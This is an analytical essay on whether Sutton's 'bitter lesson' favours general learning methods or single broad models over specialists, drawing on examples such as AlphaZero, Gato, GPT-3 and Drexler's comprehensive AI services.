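# Does the bitter lesson favour general methods or general models?

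## What the bitter lesson says and the two predictions drawn from it

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the long run of artificial intelligence (AI) research, general methods that use growing amounts of computation have beaten systems into which researchers built their own understanding of a problem. The computer scientist Rich Sutton named it in his 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. People who accept the claim still disagree about what it predicts. Some expect one broad AI system to take over the work of the specialized ones. Others expect specialized systems to survive, but to learn through training the skills that engineers once wrote into them.

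### The argument of the essay

Sutton starts from the premise that the price of computation falls exponentially. He calls this a generalization of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Most AI researchers, he argues, have worked as though the computation available to them were constant. If it were, one of the few ways to improve results would be to add domain knowledge, meaning what people know about a subject and build into a system. But the available computation increases over a period not much longer than a research project.

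The value of domain knowledge depends on the time span. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computation halves every two years. A dollar then buys a little under three times as much computation after three years, and about a thousand times as much after twenty. A piece of domain knowledge that helps a program as much as tripling its computation looks worthwhile over three years, but is close to worthless over twenty unless its benefit also grows with scale.

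Sutton sees the same sequence again and again in the field's history. Researchers build what they know into their systems, which he says always helps in the short term and is satisfying to the researcher. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

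Sutton gives practical reasons why built-in knowledge would hold back progress rather than merely matter less. Researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time to work on using more computation, and they become committed to the approach they have invested in. The added knowledge also tends to complicate a method, which makes it harder to run at a larger scale. He grants that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other" and claims only that they tend to in practice. The bitter lesson is therefore an observed regularity with some reasons behind it, and a single counterexample would weaken it without refuting it.

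Search means simulating possible courses of action and comparing where they lead. A chess program works through its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, then picks the move that leaves it best off against good play. With more computation it can search further ahead. Learning means adjusting the numbers inside a program, its parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn more reward. With more computation the program can have more parameters, train on more examples or train for longer. Neither procedure is specific to chess, so people can use it on other problems by supplying different rules or data.

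Sutton supports the argument with four histories:

- In chess, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of most researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.
- In Go, about twenty years later, search at scale, together with a sense of which positions are good that programs learned by playing themselves, made earlier efforts to encode knowledge of the game "irrelevant, or worse".
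- In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation won out in the 1970s over entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- In computer vision, neural networks that keep only a few built-in assumptions about images replaced programs that looked for edges and other features that researchers had chosen in advance.

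*Ring-Zero* (2026) follows the same sequence on a small scale. It used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. A model with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward before it would structure its answers and check its work. A model with one trillion parameters developed the same habits without that reward. However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model had already learned from a great deal of human writing before this stage of training.

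Sutton says that general methods win "in the long run" or "eventually", but he gives no dates. This makes his claim hard to refute, because a hand-built system that leads today might lose next year. The trend is therefore a better test than the current leader. The evidence supports Sutton if the learned system closes the gap each time its builders give it more computation, and counts against him if the gap stays the same through several such increases.

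### General methods and general models

A general method is a procedure, such as search or learning, that works in many domains and improves with more computation. A general model is one trained system that performs many kinds of task. The two are easy to confuse because a general method can produce either a general model or a narrow one. For example, self-play is a general method, but applying it to Go produces a system that only plays Go.

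Systems can be sorted into four kinds by where their competence comes from and how much they cover. A hand-built system gets its competence mainly from rules, features or knowledge that people wrote in. A learned specialist gets its competence mainly from training or search, and works on one task or domain.

| | Narrow: one task or domain | Broad: many kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand-built** | An expert system such as MYCIN, a program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics by following several hundred rules from physicians | Cyc, a project that began in 1984 with the aim of writing out common-sense knowledge as logical statements |
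| **Learned** | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from records of human games and from playing itself | A large language model, which learns from text and can then translate, answer questions and write code |

Real systems fall between these corners. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) asks whose knowledge the lesson is supposed to exclude, since a language model depends on text that people had to write. Such a model still belongs in the bottom row because nobody wrote its rules, but it does rely on human knowledge.

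Breadth is also a matter of degree. According to *Large Language Models Are General but Not That General*, when a leading laboratory wants its model to do well in a niche of healthcare or finance, its researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data for that niche and then clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it can practice a narrow set of tasks. Some of what looks like general ability may therefore come from giving one network many kinds of specialized training.

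### The two predictions

On the methods-only reading, the bitter lesson implies that learned systems will overtake hand-built ones, but not how broad the winning systems will be. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) take this position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They agree with Sutton about domain knowledge but distinguish it from domain specialization, which means devoting a system's data, capacity and training to one domain. They argue that as computation grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still gain from working only on proteins.

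The single-model reading adds the prediction that one broad model will also overtake learned specialists. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) contains an early statement of this prediction. The paper introduced Gato, a DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Citing Sutton, Reed and colleagues write that "generic models" that make better use of computation have tended to overtake more specialized approaches eventually, whereas Sutton wrote about "methods". Their "specialized domain-specific approaches" may partly be hand-built systems, which would be overtaken on either reading, because earlier in the paper they praise a single model for reducing the need to handcraft a system for each domain.

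Rogers instead divides readers of the essay by whether they think scale is enough. Her "soft" reading is that approaches based on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches based on computation, and her "hard" reading is that scale is all anyone needs. Someone who holds the hard view could still expect the best results from many very large specialist models.

The answer matters outside computer science because some people hope to get most of AI's benefits from narrow systems while putting off artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. One commenter on the essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* suggests keeping the ratio close to zero AGIs for every million narrow AIs until people have a much better idea of what they are doing. If the single-model reading is right, that policy would forgo more of AI's benefits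 every year, as narrow systems fell further behind what a broad one could do. Business writers already use the lesson this way against specialist products. Every's *Two Ways to Win in the Post-software Era* states, "Specialization eventually loses out to simpler systems with more compute and more training data." It is criticizing tools for finance, law and coding, which are poor examples of learned specialists because they attach a general model to an existing workflow. If the argument were sound, it would still apply to narrow systems chosen for safety. On the methods-only reading it is not sound, and the policy would have to be judged on other grounds.

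### What a fair comparison requires

On both readings, learned systems should beat hand-built ones, so no example of that kind can decide between them. To test this shared claim, one compares a hand-built system with a learned one on the same job as computation grows, which is a comparison down a column of the table. The disputed claim needs a comparison along the bottom row, between a broad learned system and a narrow learned one. Many popular examples run along the diagonal. A language model that outperforms an old rule-based medical program, for instance, is both learned and broad, so the result doesn't show which property made the difference.

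Comparisons along the bottom row can mislead too. If a language model beats a specialist after a thousand times as much training computation (called compute from here on), its breadth may have helped, or the specialist might have won with the same compute. Extra data or a later date creates the same ambiguity. On Sutton's premise, a system from 2026 will usually have had more compute than one from 2021, whatever either of them does, and its builders will have had five more years of better techniques to draw on. A specialist from 2026 would share those advantages. The sentence from Every clearly has this problem, since it describes the simpler systems as having more compute and more data but attributes the loss to specialization.

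Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers to ask whether language models can replace architectures designed for tables, graphs, proteins and other structured data. Where the two had been tested directly against each other, he traced apparent ties to causes other than equal skill. In some cases, one system had information that the other lacked, or the language model had been trained on the test material. In others, a separate program did the computation. For example, a language model may write code that calls XGBoost, a standard program for learning from tables, which then makes the predictions.

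The way a graph is put into words can also change a model's score. Rezaee cites an experiment by Fatemi and colleagues that changed only how the graph was described and kept the graph, task and model the same. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. That choice alone could determine whether a specialist beats the model. Rezaee screened the papers by himself, which he acknowledges as a limitation, so his overall verdict deserves some caution, but his list of what can go wrong is still useful.

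"Equal compute" can mean two things when a broad model is compared with specialists. With twenty tasks, for example, an experimenter can give the broad model and each specialist enough compute to train one large model, in which case the specialists together use twenty times as much as the broad model. Or the experimenter can give the broad model that amount and split an equal amount among the specialists, so that each gets a twentieth. The broad model is much more likely to outperform the specialists in the second comparison.

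An experiment in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) resembles the first arrangement, with network size in place of compute. The researchers trained networks to predict what happens next in Atari games, using one model for all the games and separate models for individual games, each 24 layers deep. In the four games for which they plotted the comparison, the separate models made smaller errors on data held back from training. That is evidence that sharing a network of fixed size among games makes its predictions less accurate. It does not show that separate models are the better use of a fixed total, because each game had a full-size network to itself. The essay *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* offers a clear prediction, rather than a result, for the second arrangement: with equal data, compute and memory, a thousand different narrow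 networks will outperform a single AGI on a real business or military objective.

Supporters of the single-model reading have a reasonable objection to this matching. Reed and colleagues count among the benefits of a single model that it can learn from any data engineers can turn into a sequence, which gives it more data and more varied data. If the extra data is the reason to build a broad model, an experimenter who equalizes the data removes that advantage. The right comparison therefore depends on the question. To find out whether breadth itself improves performance, one has to match compute, data and date as closely as possible. To forecast which systems people will use, one should include the advantages broad models are likely to have, such as larger budgets if a developer can spread the cost over many uses. But the forecaster then has to show that specialists could not get the same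 resources, which a score from an unmatched comparison does not establish.

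## The view that the lesson concerns methods only

On the methods-only reading, the bitter lesson concerns how researchers should build a system, not how many things the system should do. Sutton's examples are good evidence for this reading, because the winning systems in all four did only one kind of work.

### What the winners in Sutton's examples could do

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, only played chess, and much of its speed came from chips built for chess. In his notes on Sutton's essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue also contained a lot of human knowledge. It judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of them from experts. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own side's pawn if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's designers thought this feature was critical in the second game of the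 match. Deep Blue is therefore a weaker example of computation beating knowledge than Sutton suggests, but it is still an example of a specialised system winning.

According to Sutton, the chess researchers who lost complained that brute-force search was not a general strategy. They were wrong about the method, since search later worked in Go too. But nobody taught Deep Blue to play Go. Other people wrote new programs that played only Go, and they took the idea of searching at scale from chess.

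In speech recognition, too, general methods produced specialised models. The statistical systems that won in the 1970s used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities. These systems only turned recordings into words. Statistical methods spread through the rest of language processing over several decades, but for most of that time teams trained separate models for translation and transcription. In vision, convolutional networks won. They apply the same small filters at every place in an image. The design works for both tumours and traffic signs, but each network learned only the categories its builders trained it on.

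So a narrow system can be a good example of the bitter lesson. But none of the contests in the four histories included a broad system strong enough to compete, so the histories are not evidence that narrow systems beat broad ones.

### AlphaZero: one algorithm and three networks

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing itself, separates the method from the model more cleanly than any of these. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. How often it tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, *π*, which reflects the search as well as the network's first impression. When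 the game ends, the rules supply the actual result, *z*. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to reduce this quantity:

(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The squared term penalizes bad forecasts of the result, the middle term penalizes move probabilities that differ from those the search produced, and the last term, weighted by the constant *c*, penalizes large parameters. The improved network then guides the search in later games, which produces better games to learn from, and nothing in this loop is specific to chess.

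Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), used the same algorithm, network architecture and settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration and the schedule for the size of each adjustment to the network. They also removed a technique that AlphaGo Zero, the program's predecessor, had used for Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of the position, so AlphaGo Zero could make eight training positions out of one. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward.

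The trained networks were separate, and each started from random parameters. The researchers also gave the program the rules of each game and an encoding for its positions and moves. Their 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describes these encodings, which appear in the top two rows below. The remaining rows come from the 2018 paper.

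| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input to the network** | 8 × 8 board, 119 layers of information | 9 × 9 board, 362 layers | 19 × 19 board, 17 layers |
| **Moves it chooses among** | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| **Training time** | About 9 hours | About 12 hours | About 13 days |
| **Opponent** | Stockfish, mainly hand-built | Elmo, mainly hand-built | AlphaGo Zero, a learned specialist |
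| **Result for AlphaZero** | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws | Won 91.2% of games | Won 61% of games |

The chess network could not take a Go position as input, because the layers of information used to represent positions differ between the two games. Training on one game also did not reduce the computation needed for the next. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips, called TPUs, to generate games and 16 second-generation ones to train the networks. If all 5,000 ran throughout, generating the games took about 45,000 chip-hours for chess, 60,000 for shogi and 1.56 million for Go.

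The matches against Stockfish and Elmo set a learned narrow system against a hand-built narrow system, so both readings of the bitter lesson predict the result. The chess match may not have been even, because Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores while AlphaZero had four TPUs as well as 44 cores. But AlphaZero also beat Stockfish when it had only a tenth of the thinking time.

In Go, both players were learned specialists. The match showed that a method that assumes less about Go could keep up with one that assumes more after the same number of training steps. This was not the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, which eventually trained for more than four times as many steps. None of the matches compared a general model with a specialist, because none involved a network that could play more than one game.

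Each of the AlphaZero networks that won these matches played a single game. This is easy to overlook because people call AlphaZero general. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, calls it the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong, which is true of the algorithm but not of any one network.

### Why specialization might keep its value

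Goldfeder and colleagues base their case on the distinction between domain knowledge and domain specialization. AlphaZero's Go network, for example, had almost no built-in knowledge of Go strategy but was completely specialized in Go.

Sutton's reasons for distrusting built-in knowledge give this view some support, because they mostly do not apply to specialization. Restricting a program to Go takes none of the time that encoding expert knowledge does and, if anything, makes the program simpler. A specialist can also use any additional computation entirely on its one domain. Someone can therefore accept all of Sutton's claims about knowledge and still expect specialists to last.

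The exception is a domain where data runs out. AlphaZero could always generate more data by playing itself, but a system that predicts protein structures can't generate new laboratory measurements. If a specialized model has already learned what it can from the data in its field, more computation may improve it little, and a broad model that can draw on related fields may catch up.

Goldfeder and colleagues illustrate their view with an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry. They expect it to be worse at each task than a specialist in that task, since it must divide its capacity between the two and training on one may interfere with the other. They cite DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as an example of what concentrating on one problem can achieve. AlphaFold's success shows that a specialist can be excellent, but showing that breadth would have made it worse would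 take a comparison with an equally well-resourced broad model. The choice of laundry also helps their case, because it has little in common with protein folding. Pairing proteins with something more closely related, such as drug molecules, would have been a harder test.

Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system might match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each input to a part of the network that handles only that kind of task. This is a large concession, because one trained system that performs many kinds of task is still a general model. If it beat every separate specialist, both they and supporters of the single-model reading could claim the result as support for their view.

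### The no-free-lunch argument

Goldfeder and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect specialists to outperform generalists. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, a result known as a "no free lunch" theorem. A similar result holds for learning.

Suppose there are ten lights, each either on or off, and a program has to guess the state of the tenth from the other nine. Whatever the states of those nine, exactly two patterns fit, one with the tenth light on and one with it off. Any rule for guessing is therefore right half the time on average across all 1,024 possible patterns, whether it copies the majority, does the opposite or ignores the other lights. To do better, the program needs a correct assumption about which patterns are likely.

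Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem, and that a system with a narrower target can fit it better. The theorem supports only the first claim. It averages over every possible problem, and nearly all of them contain no pattern to learn. The problems people care about are a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and they share many regularities. For example, neighbouring points in a photograph usually belong to the same object, and small changes in a cause usually have small effects. An algorithm whose assumptions fit these regularities might be the best one for every task people want done without contradicting the theorem. The theorem does not favour specialised algorithms either, since one designed for proteins also does no better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

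AlphaZero is a small piece of evidence against drawing too much from the theorem, since its general method won at chess despite fitting the game imperfectly. Silver and colleagues explain that a convolutional network suits Go particularly well, because the rules are the same everywhere on the board. It suits chess less well, because a pawn's options depend on where it stands and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero used the same architecture for both games and still beat a world-champion chess program.

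In another version of the argument, Goldfeder and colleagues start from a limited supply of energy. If a system spreads this energy over infinitely many tasks, almost nothing is left for each one. This is an argument against a system that can do anything computable, which is one of the definitions of AGI they criticize. It is much weaker against a system that has to do a few thousand related tasks, because what the system learns for one task may help with another. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure. Only experiments can settle how much it helps.

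Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a related objection before Goldfeder and colleagues' paper came out. In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, and Hassabis replied that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that human brains and foundation models (large networks trained on broad data that developers can adapt to particular tasks) could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people have finite time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

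Hassabis is right that a system can be very general without being universal, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule that out. But what an architecture could learn in theory shows only that the method is general. AlphaZero's architecture could learn any of three games, yet Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each. Hassabis's reply doesn't settle whether, in practice, one trained system would outperform systems that each spent the same budget on a single task.

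### Drexler's AI services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, based a forecast on the difference between learning and competence in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published two months before Sutton's essay. He argues that general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities, and that the system using those capabilities need not have this ability. A general learning algorithm, he writes, "would enable but not entail the learning of any particular competence".

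He imagines a development process, run by people at first and increasingly automated later, that designs, trains, tests and updates AI systems. One system might translate languages, another design aircraft and a third prove theorems. Each has a bounded job, so the generality is in the process that makes them. He calls the whole collection "comprehensive AI services" because together the systems could cover almost any task.

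Drexler gives engineering reasons for this arrangement. A translation system doesn't need the machinery that develops new AI systems, so including it would be wasteful. Developers can test a stable product with a defined job before they release it. They can also collect experience from many copies, such as the cars in a self-driving fleet, and use it to train a better version centrally.

A system with a bounded job can still benefit from broad training. Drexler suggests that a translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, which it would use only to translate. Its job would be narrow, but it would have learned from very broad data. His forecast therefore supports domain specialization less strongly than it first appears to, because full specialization includes devoting the training data to one domain.

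*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, criticizes Drexler's report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS) for leaving out foundation models. The essay reads him as suggesting that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, although it grants that he may not have meant this. In its hypothetical example, developers could either spend $1 trillion training a system from scratch for each task, or spend $999 billion once on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. The costs are the same for one task, but for a hundred tasks the separate systems would cost $100 trillion and the adapted ones about $1.1 trillion.

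The saving depends on the assumption that adapting the model costs about a thousandth as much as building it, which will be more accurate for some tasks than others. But the example shows how a broad model could be the cheapest way to make specialists. According to the essay, specialists will still exist because large general models cost more to run. Once developers have adapted a model to translation, they have a reason to shrink it until it can do little else.

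In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler later judged that his abstract model fits "quite well", although language models turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagrees and sees a trend towards one huge system, citing GPT-4 as more unified than readers of Drexler would have expected. If the essay is right, the methods-only reading could be correct about the systems people use but leave out the fact that most of them descend from a few broad models.

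### Why one winner per domain does not mean one winner overall

The bitter lesson, if it is true, supports the claim that each domain has some learned system that eventually beats the hand-built ones. The single-model reading needs the stronger claim that a single learned system eventually beats the learned specialists in every domain.

The stronger claim does not follow, because a different learned system could win in each domain. Suppose chess, shogi and Go were the only domains and AlphaZero's three networks were the only learned systems. Learning would have beaten hand-coding in every domain, yet there would be no general model. The two claims also involve different opponents. A broad model that played chess better than the Stockfish of 2016 but worse than AlphaZero would have beaten the hand-built system and lost to the specialist.

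The methods-only reading does not imply that specialists will last. Supporters of the single-model reading could fill the gap in their argument with another premise, such as that learning about many domains makes a system better at each of them. If that is true, one model could outperform all the specialists. This would be consistent with the methods-only reading, which includes no prediction about breadth.

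Goldfeder and colleagues do make a prediction that needs its own evidence. The no-free-lunch theorem does not provide it, and neither do Sutton's examples, because none of them included a strong broad competitor. Better evidence would come from how the specialists' lead over equally well-resourced broad models changes as computation increases. If the lead shrank with each increase, specialization would be losing its value as domain knowledge did.

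## The view that the lesson extends to models

None of Sutton's four examples includes a broad system that could have won, so people who expect one broad model to overtake specialised ones need reasons beyond these examples. They have offered several since 2017, mostly while building such models.

### How the claim changed in the Gato paper

Reed and colleagues restated Sutton's claim about general methods as one about "generic models". Sutton argued that general methods overtake approaches that rely on built-in human knowledge, but in the restated claim generic models overtake specialized approaches, whatever the source of their knowledge. AlphaZero's Go network is therefore a success for general methods under Sutton's claim, but under the restated one it is a specialized approach that a generic model should eventually overtake.

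The restatement appears in a list of the benefits of using a single network for all tasks, so "model" must mean more there than a type of network. A generic type of network is close to a general method. Reed and colleagues knew the difference, because later in the paper they distinguish sharing an architecture between tasks from sharing one set of trained parameters, and they note that most researchers share only the architecture. In their introduction, they therefore cite Sutton in support of a practice that none of his examples involved.

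### What Gato could do

Reed and colleagues converted all of Gato's data into sequences of tokens, the small units that a language model reads and writes. A token could represent part of a word, an Atari button press or a patch of an image. They turned continuous quantities, such as the force at a robot's joint, into tokens by sorting them into 1,024 bins. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 1.2 billion parameters to predict the next token. Its training score counted only text and actions, so it never had to predict what it would see next. To play a game, Gato predicts a button press, receives the new screen and predicts again. Many tasks look alike at the start, so the researchers showed it a recorded demonstration of the task they wanted.

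Most of these recordings came from specialists. For the simulated tasks, the researchers recorded agents that had each trained on a particular environment, and found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of the highest score the specialist could sustain. Because Gato learned by imitating these recordings, its results could show that one network can hold many skills, but not that developers can do without specialists.

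Gato scored more than half as well as the specialists on over 450 of its 604 tasks. The clearest test of breadth was in Atari, where Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same design and size only on 51 Atari games. This network beat the average human in 44 of them, while Gato reached that level in 23. In the other seven games, the players in the training data were also below the human average, so the Atari network did about as well as its data allowed. Gato came closer to the specialists on other tasks. At the hardest level of BabyAI, a simulated world in which an agent follows written instructions, it succeeded in 75% of attempts, against 77% and 90% for two systems trained only on that level. On a real robot, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as a system trained only for that task.

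Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would do better at Atari, since they had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time. They tested three sizes, from 79 million parameters upwards, and performance improved with each increase. But they did not report results for an Atari specialist at each size, so their results don't show whether the gap between Gato and a specialist was closing. Less than a tenth of Gato's training data came from the 51 Atari games, so the specialist may also have had much more practice at them. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a survey of AI that acts through a real or simulated body, concluded that Gato did not yet "fully benefit from a shared framework", which seems fair.

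### The idea before and after Gato

Two years before Sutton's essay, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017), in *One Model To Learn Them All*, objected that researchers had to design and tune a new network for every problem. They trained one network on eight tasks: recognizing speech, classifying images, captioning images, analysing grammar, and translating in both directions between English and German and between English and French. It performed well below the best systems of the time. In image classification, its top five guesses included the right answer 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the best system. The joint network did about as well as copies trained on one task each where data were plentiful, and better where data were scarce. However, it had 240 specialized sub-networks in each of two layers, while the single-task copies had only 60 in each.

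In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and went further by dropping task-specific training. Developers usually fine-tuned a general model, which meant training it further on thousands of examples of one task. Brown and colleagues instead described the task to GPT-3 in ordinary language, sometimes with a few worked examples, and did not change its parameters. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly from the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score was as good as that of the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 did much worse on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference. Language models have improved greatly since, so these scores matter mainly as the first strong sign that the approach could work.

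In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen took GPT-3 as evidence for a wider theory, the "strong scaling hypothesis". It holds that once researchers have an architecture they can apply fairly uniformly, they need only train ever larger networks on varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all of it. Branwen restates Sutton's bitter lesson as "the harder and bigger, the better". "Bigger" is close to Sutton's original, but Branwen adds "harder", by which he means training on more numerous and more difficult tasks. He contrasts this approach with the one he attributes to DeepMind at the time, which was to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one and scale each of them.

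In Google's *Introducing Pathways* (2021), Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, argued that training a new network from random parameters for every task is wasteful, like forgetting how to balance and leap each time you learn a new skill. He wanted one model for "thousands or millions of things", which could use what it had learned about elevation from aerial photographs to help predict floods. Only the relevant parts of the network would run for each task. Dean's proposal is a broad model with specialists inside it, an arrangement that Goldfeder and colleagues concede might perform as well as separate specialist models. Google reported in *Understanding the world through language* that it had used Pathways to train PaLM, a language model that covered hundreds of text tasks, a much narrower range than Dean had planned.

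According to *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025), training agents like Gato from scratch takes so much computation that researchers have begun to build on models already trained on text and images. One result is the Generalist Embodied Agent, described in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024). It picked up objects in 83% of attempts in unfamiliar simulated scenes, and outperformed a policy trained with direct access to the simulator's exact state. Its developers say it beats or closely matches specialist systems. That is a better result than Gato's, but the agent began with what its underlying model had already learned, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth.

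The view is still current. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, published in October 2026, says that "rather than learning a separate model for every environment and task", an agent should acquire reusable knowledge of objects and physical dynamics and adapt it. This is a design goal, and the paper says only that agents "may benefit" from it. Dean told Fortune (2026) that a single model can have PhD-level expertise "across many different domains", but he did not claim that it would beat specialists. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that the bitter lesson is "basically the same" as the "Big Blob of Compute", a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017. He added that his document was not about language models in particular, and he mentioned the separate game-playing systems of that period. His version is therefore compatible with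 the lesson favouring either general methods or general models.

### The argument in four premises

None of these people sets out the whole argument for a single winner, but their reasons can be extended into one:

1. The boundary of a task is a human choice, so a system confined to one task contains the kind of human knowledge that the bitter lesson warns against.
2. The data in any one domain run out, so beyond some point extra compute is useful only with data from other domains.
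3. A model that has to predict very varied data will learn skills that many tasks share.
4. A model that takes instructions in ordinary language can do tasks for which nobody has trained a specialist.

If all four are true, a broad model should gain more than a specialist from each increase in compute and should eventually overtake it.

### Whether a task boundary is built-in knowledge

Kaiser and colleagues complained that people designed a network for each problem. The complaint can be extended to the way people divide intelligence into problems such as translation, grammar and image recognition. Sutton advises researchers not to build in their own ideas about the contents of minds, such as ideas about objects or space, and to build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover them. Dividing intelligence into separate problems is arguably another such idea.

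Parsing, or breaking a sentence into its grammatical parts, is the best example. It was one of the eight tasks that Kaiser and colleagues chose. Researchers built parsers largely because they thought a program would need them to translate or to answer questions. Language models now do both without producing a parse, so treating parsing as a separate task did assume a theory of how to process language, and that theory turned out to be unnecessary.

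Most task boundaries, however, specify what someone wants rather than how to get it. A request for a chess program contains no theory of chess, so faster computers will not make it obsolete. Building a general model also still involves human choices about tasks. Reed and colleagues chose Gato's 604 tasks and manually gave extra weight to some of the larger and better datasets.

A biologist may want a protein's structure for its own sake, but a drug company may want it only as a step towards a working drug, and a system trained to find the drug directly might skip that step. A task's boundary can also determine what data a system learns from. If developers train a flood model only on river levels, they are assuming that aerial photographs would add nothing useful, which could be wrong. But they can correct this by adding the photographs, without training the model on unrelated tasks. The premise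 is therefore a good argument against restricting a model's data or adding unnecessary intermediate steps, but a poor one against building a model for a narrow job.

### What happens when one domain runs out of data

Researchers often summarize how a network's error, *L*, falls with scale in a formula like this:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error that remains however large *N* and *D* become. The other letters are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. More compute allows a larger *N*, but if the domain has no more data, the last term stops shrinking.

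Now suppose that each example from outside the domain is worth *k* examples from inside it. This is a simplification, since the value of outside data will vary. Adding *M* outside examples then changes the effective amount of data from *D* to *D* + *kM*, so the premise depends on *k* and on how large *M* is relative to *D*. If *k* is 0.01, a hundred million outside examples are worth a million inside ones. That multiplies the data of a field with 100,000 examples by eleven, but adds only 0.1% to the data of a field with a billion. If the outside data interfere with the task, *k* is negative.

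So the premise is strongest where data are scarce. Search engine builders seem to hold a similar view. *Deep Domain Specialisation for single-model multi-domain learning to rank* (Felfel and Missault, 2024) reports that search engine builders often train a separate model for each region or language because they believe this works best when there is enough data.

Some specialists can also make their own data, as AlphaZero did. Reed and colleagues point out that a strong agent with a simulator can generate "massive amounts of high quality data". Sutton rejects synthetic data as "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and wants agents to learn from their own experience instead. Such an agent would keep getting new data as long as it kept acting, even in a single domain.

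### Whether broad prediction produces shared skills

Branwen gives the fullest defence of this premise. He measures a model's error in bits per character, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it would still need to identify the next character of a text. Random guessing has an error of 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies lowers this to about 5, and learning spelling lowers it to 3 or 4. Between 1 and 2 bits, the model's writing sounds human for a few sentences, but people reach about 0.7. Branwen argues that the remaining gap is mostly understanding, such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt or that a dead character stays dead, and that the model has to learn such things to predict better.

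Branwen uses arithmetic to explain why a network would learn a skill instead of memorizing answers. Memorizing works when there are few sums, but there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and at some point learning to add takes up less of the network than storing the results. Branwen also cites experiments with video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, whereas agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. This is good evidence that variety encourages general skills, but weaker evidence for training across domains, because a specialist in one game can also train on thousands of levels.

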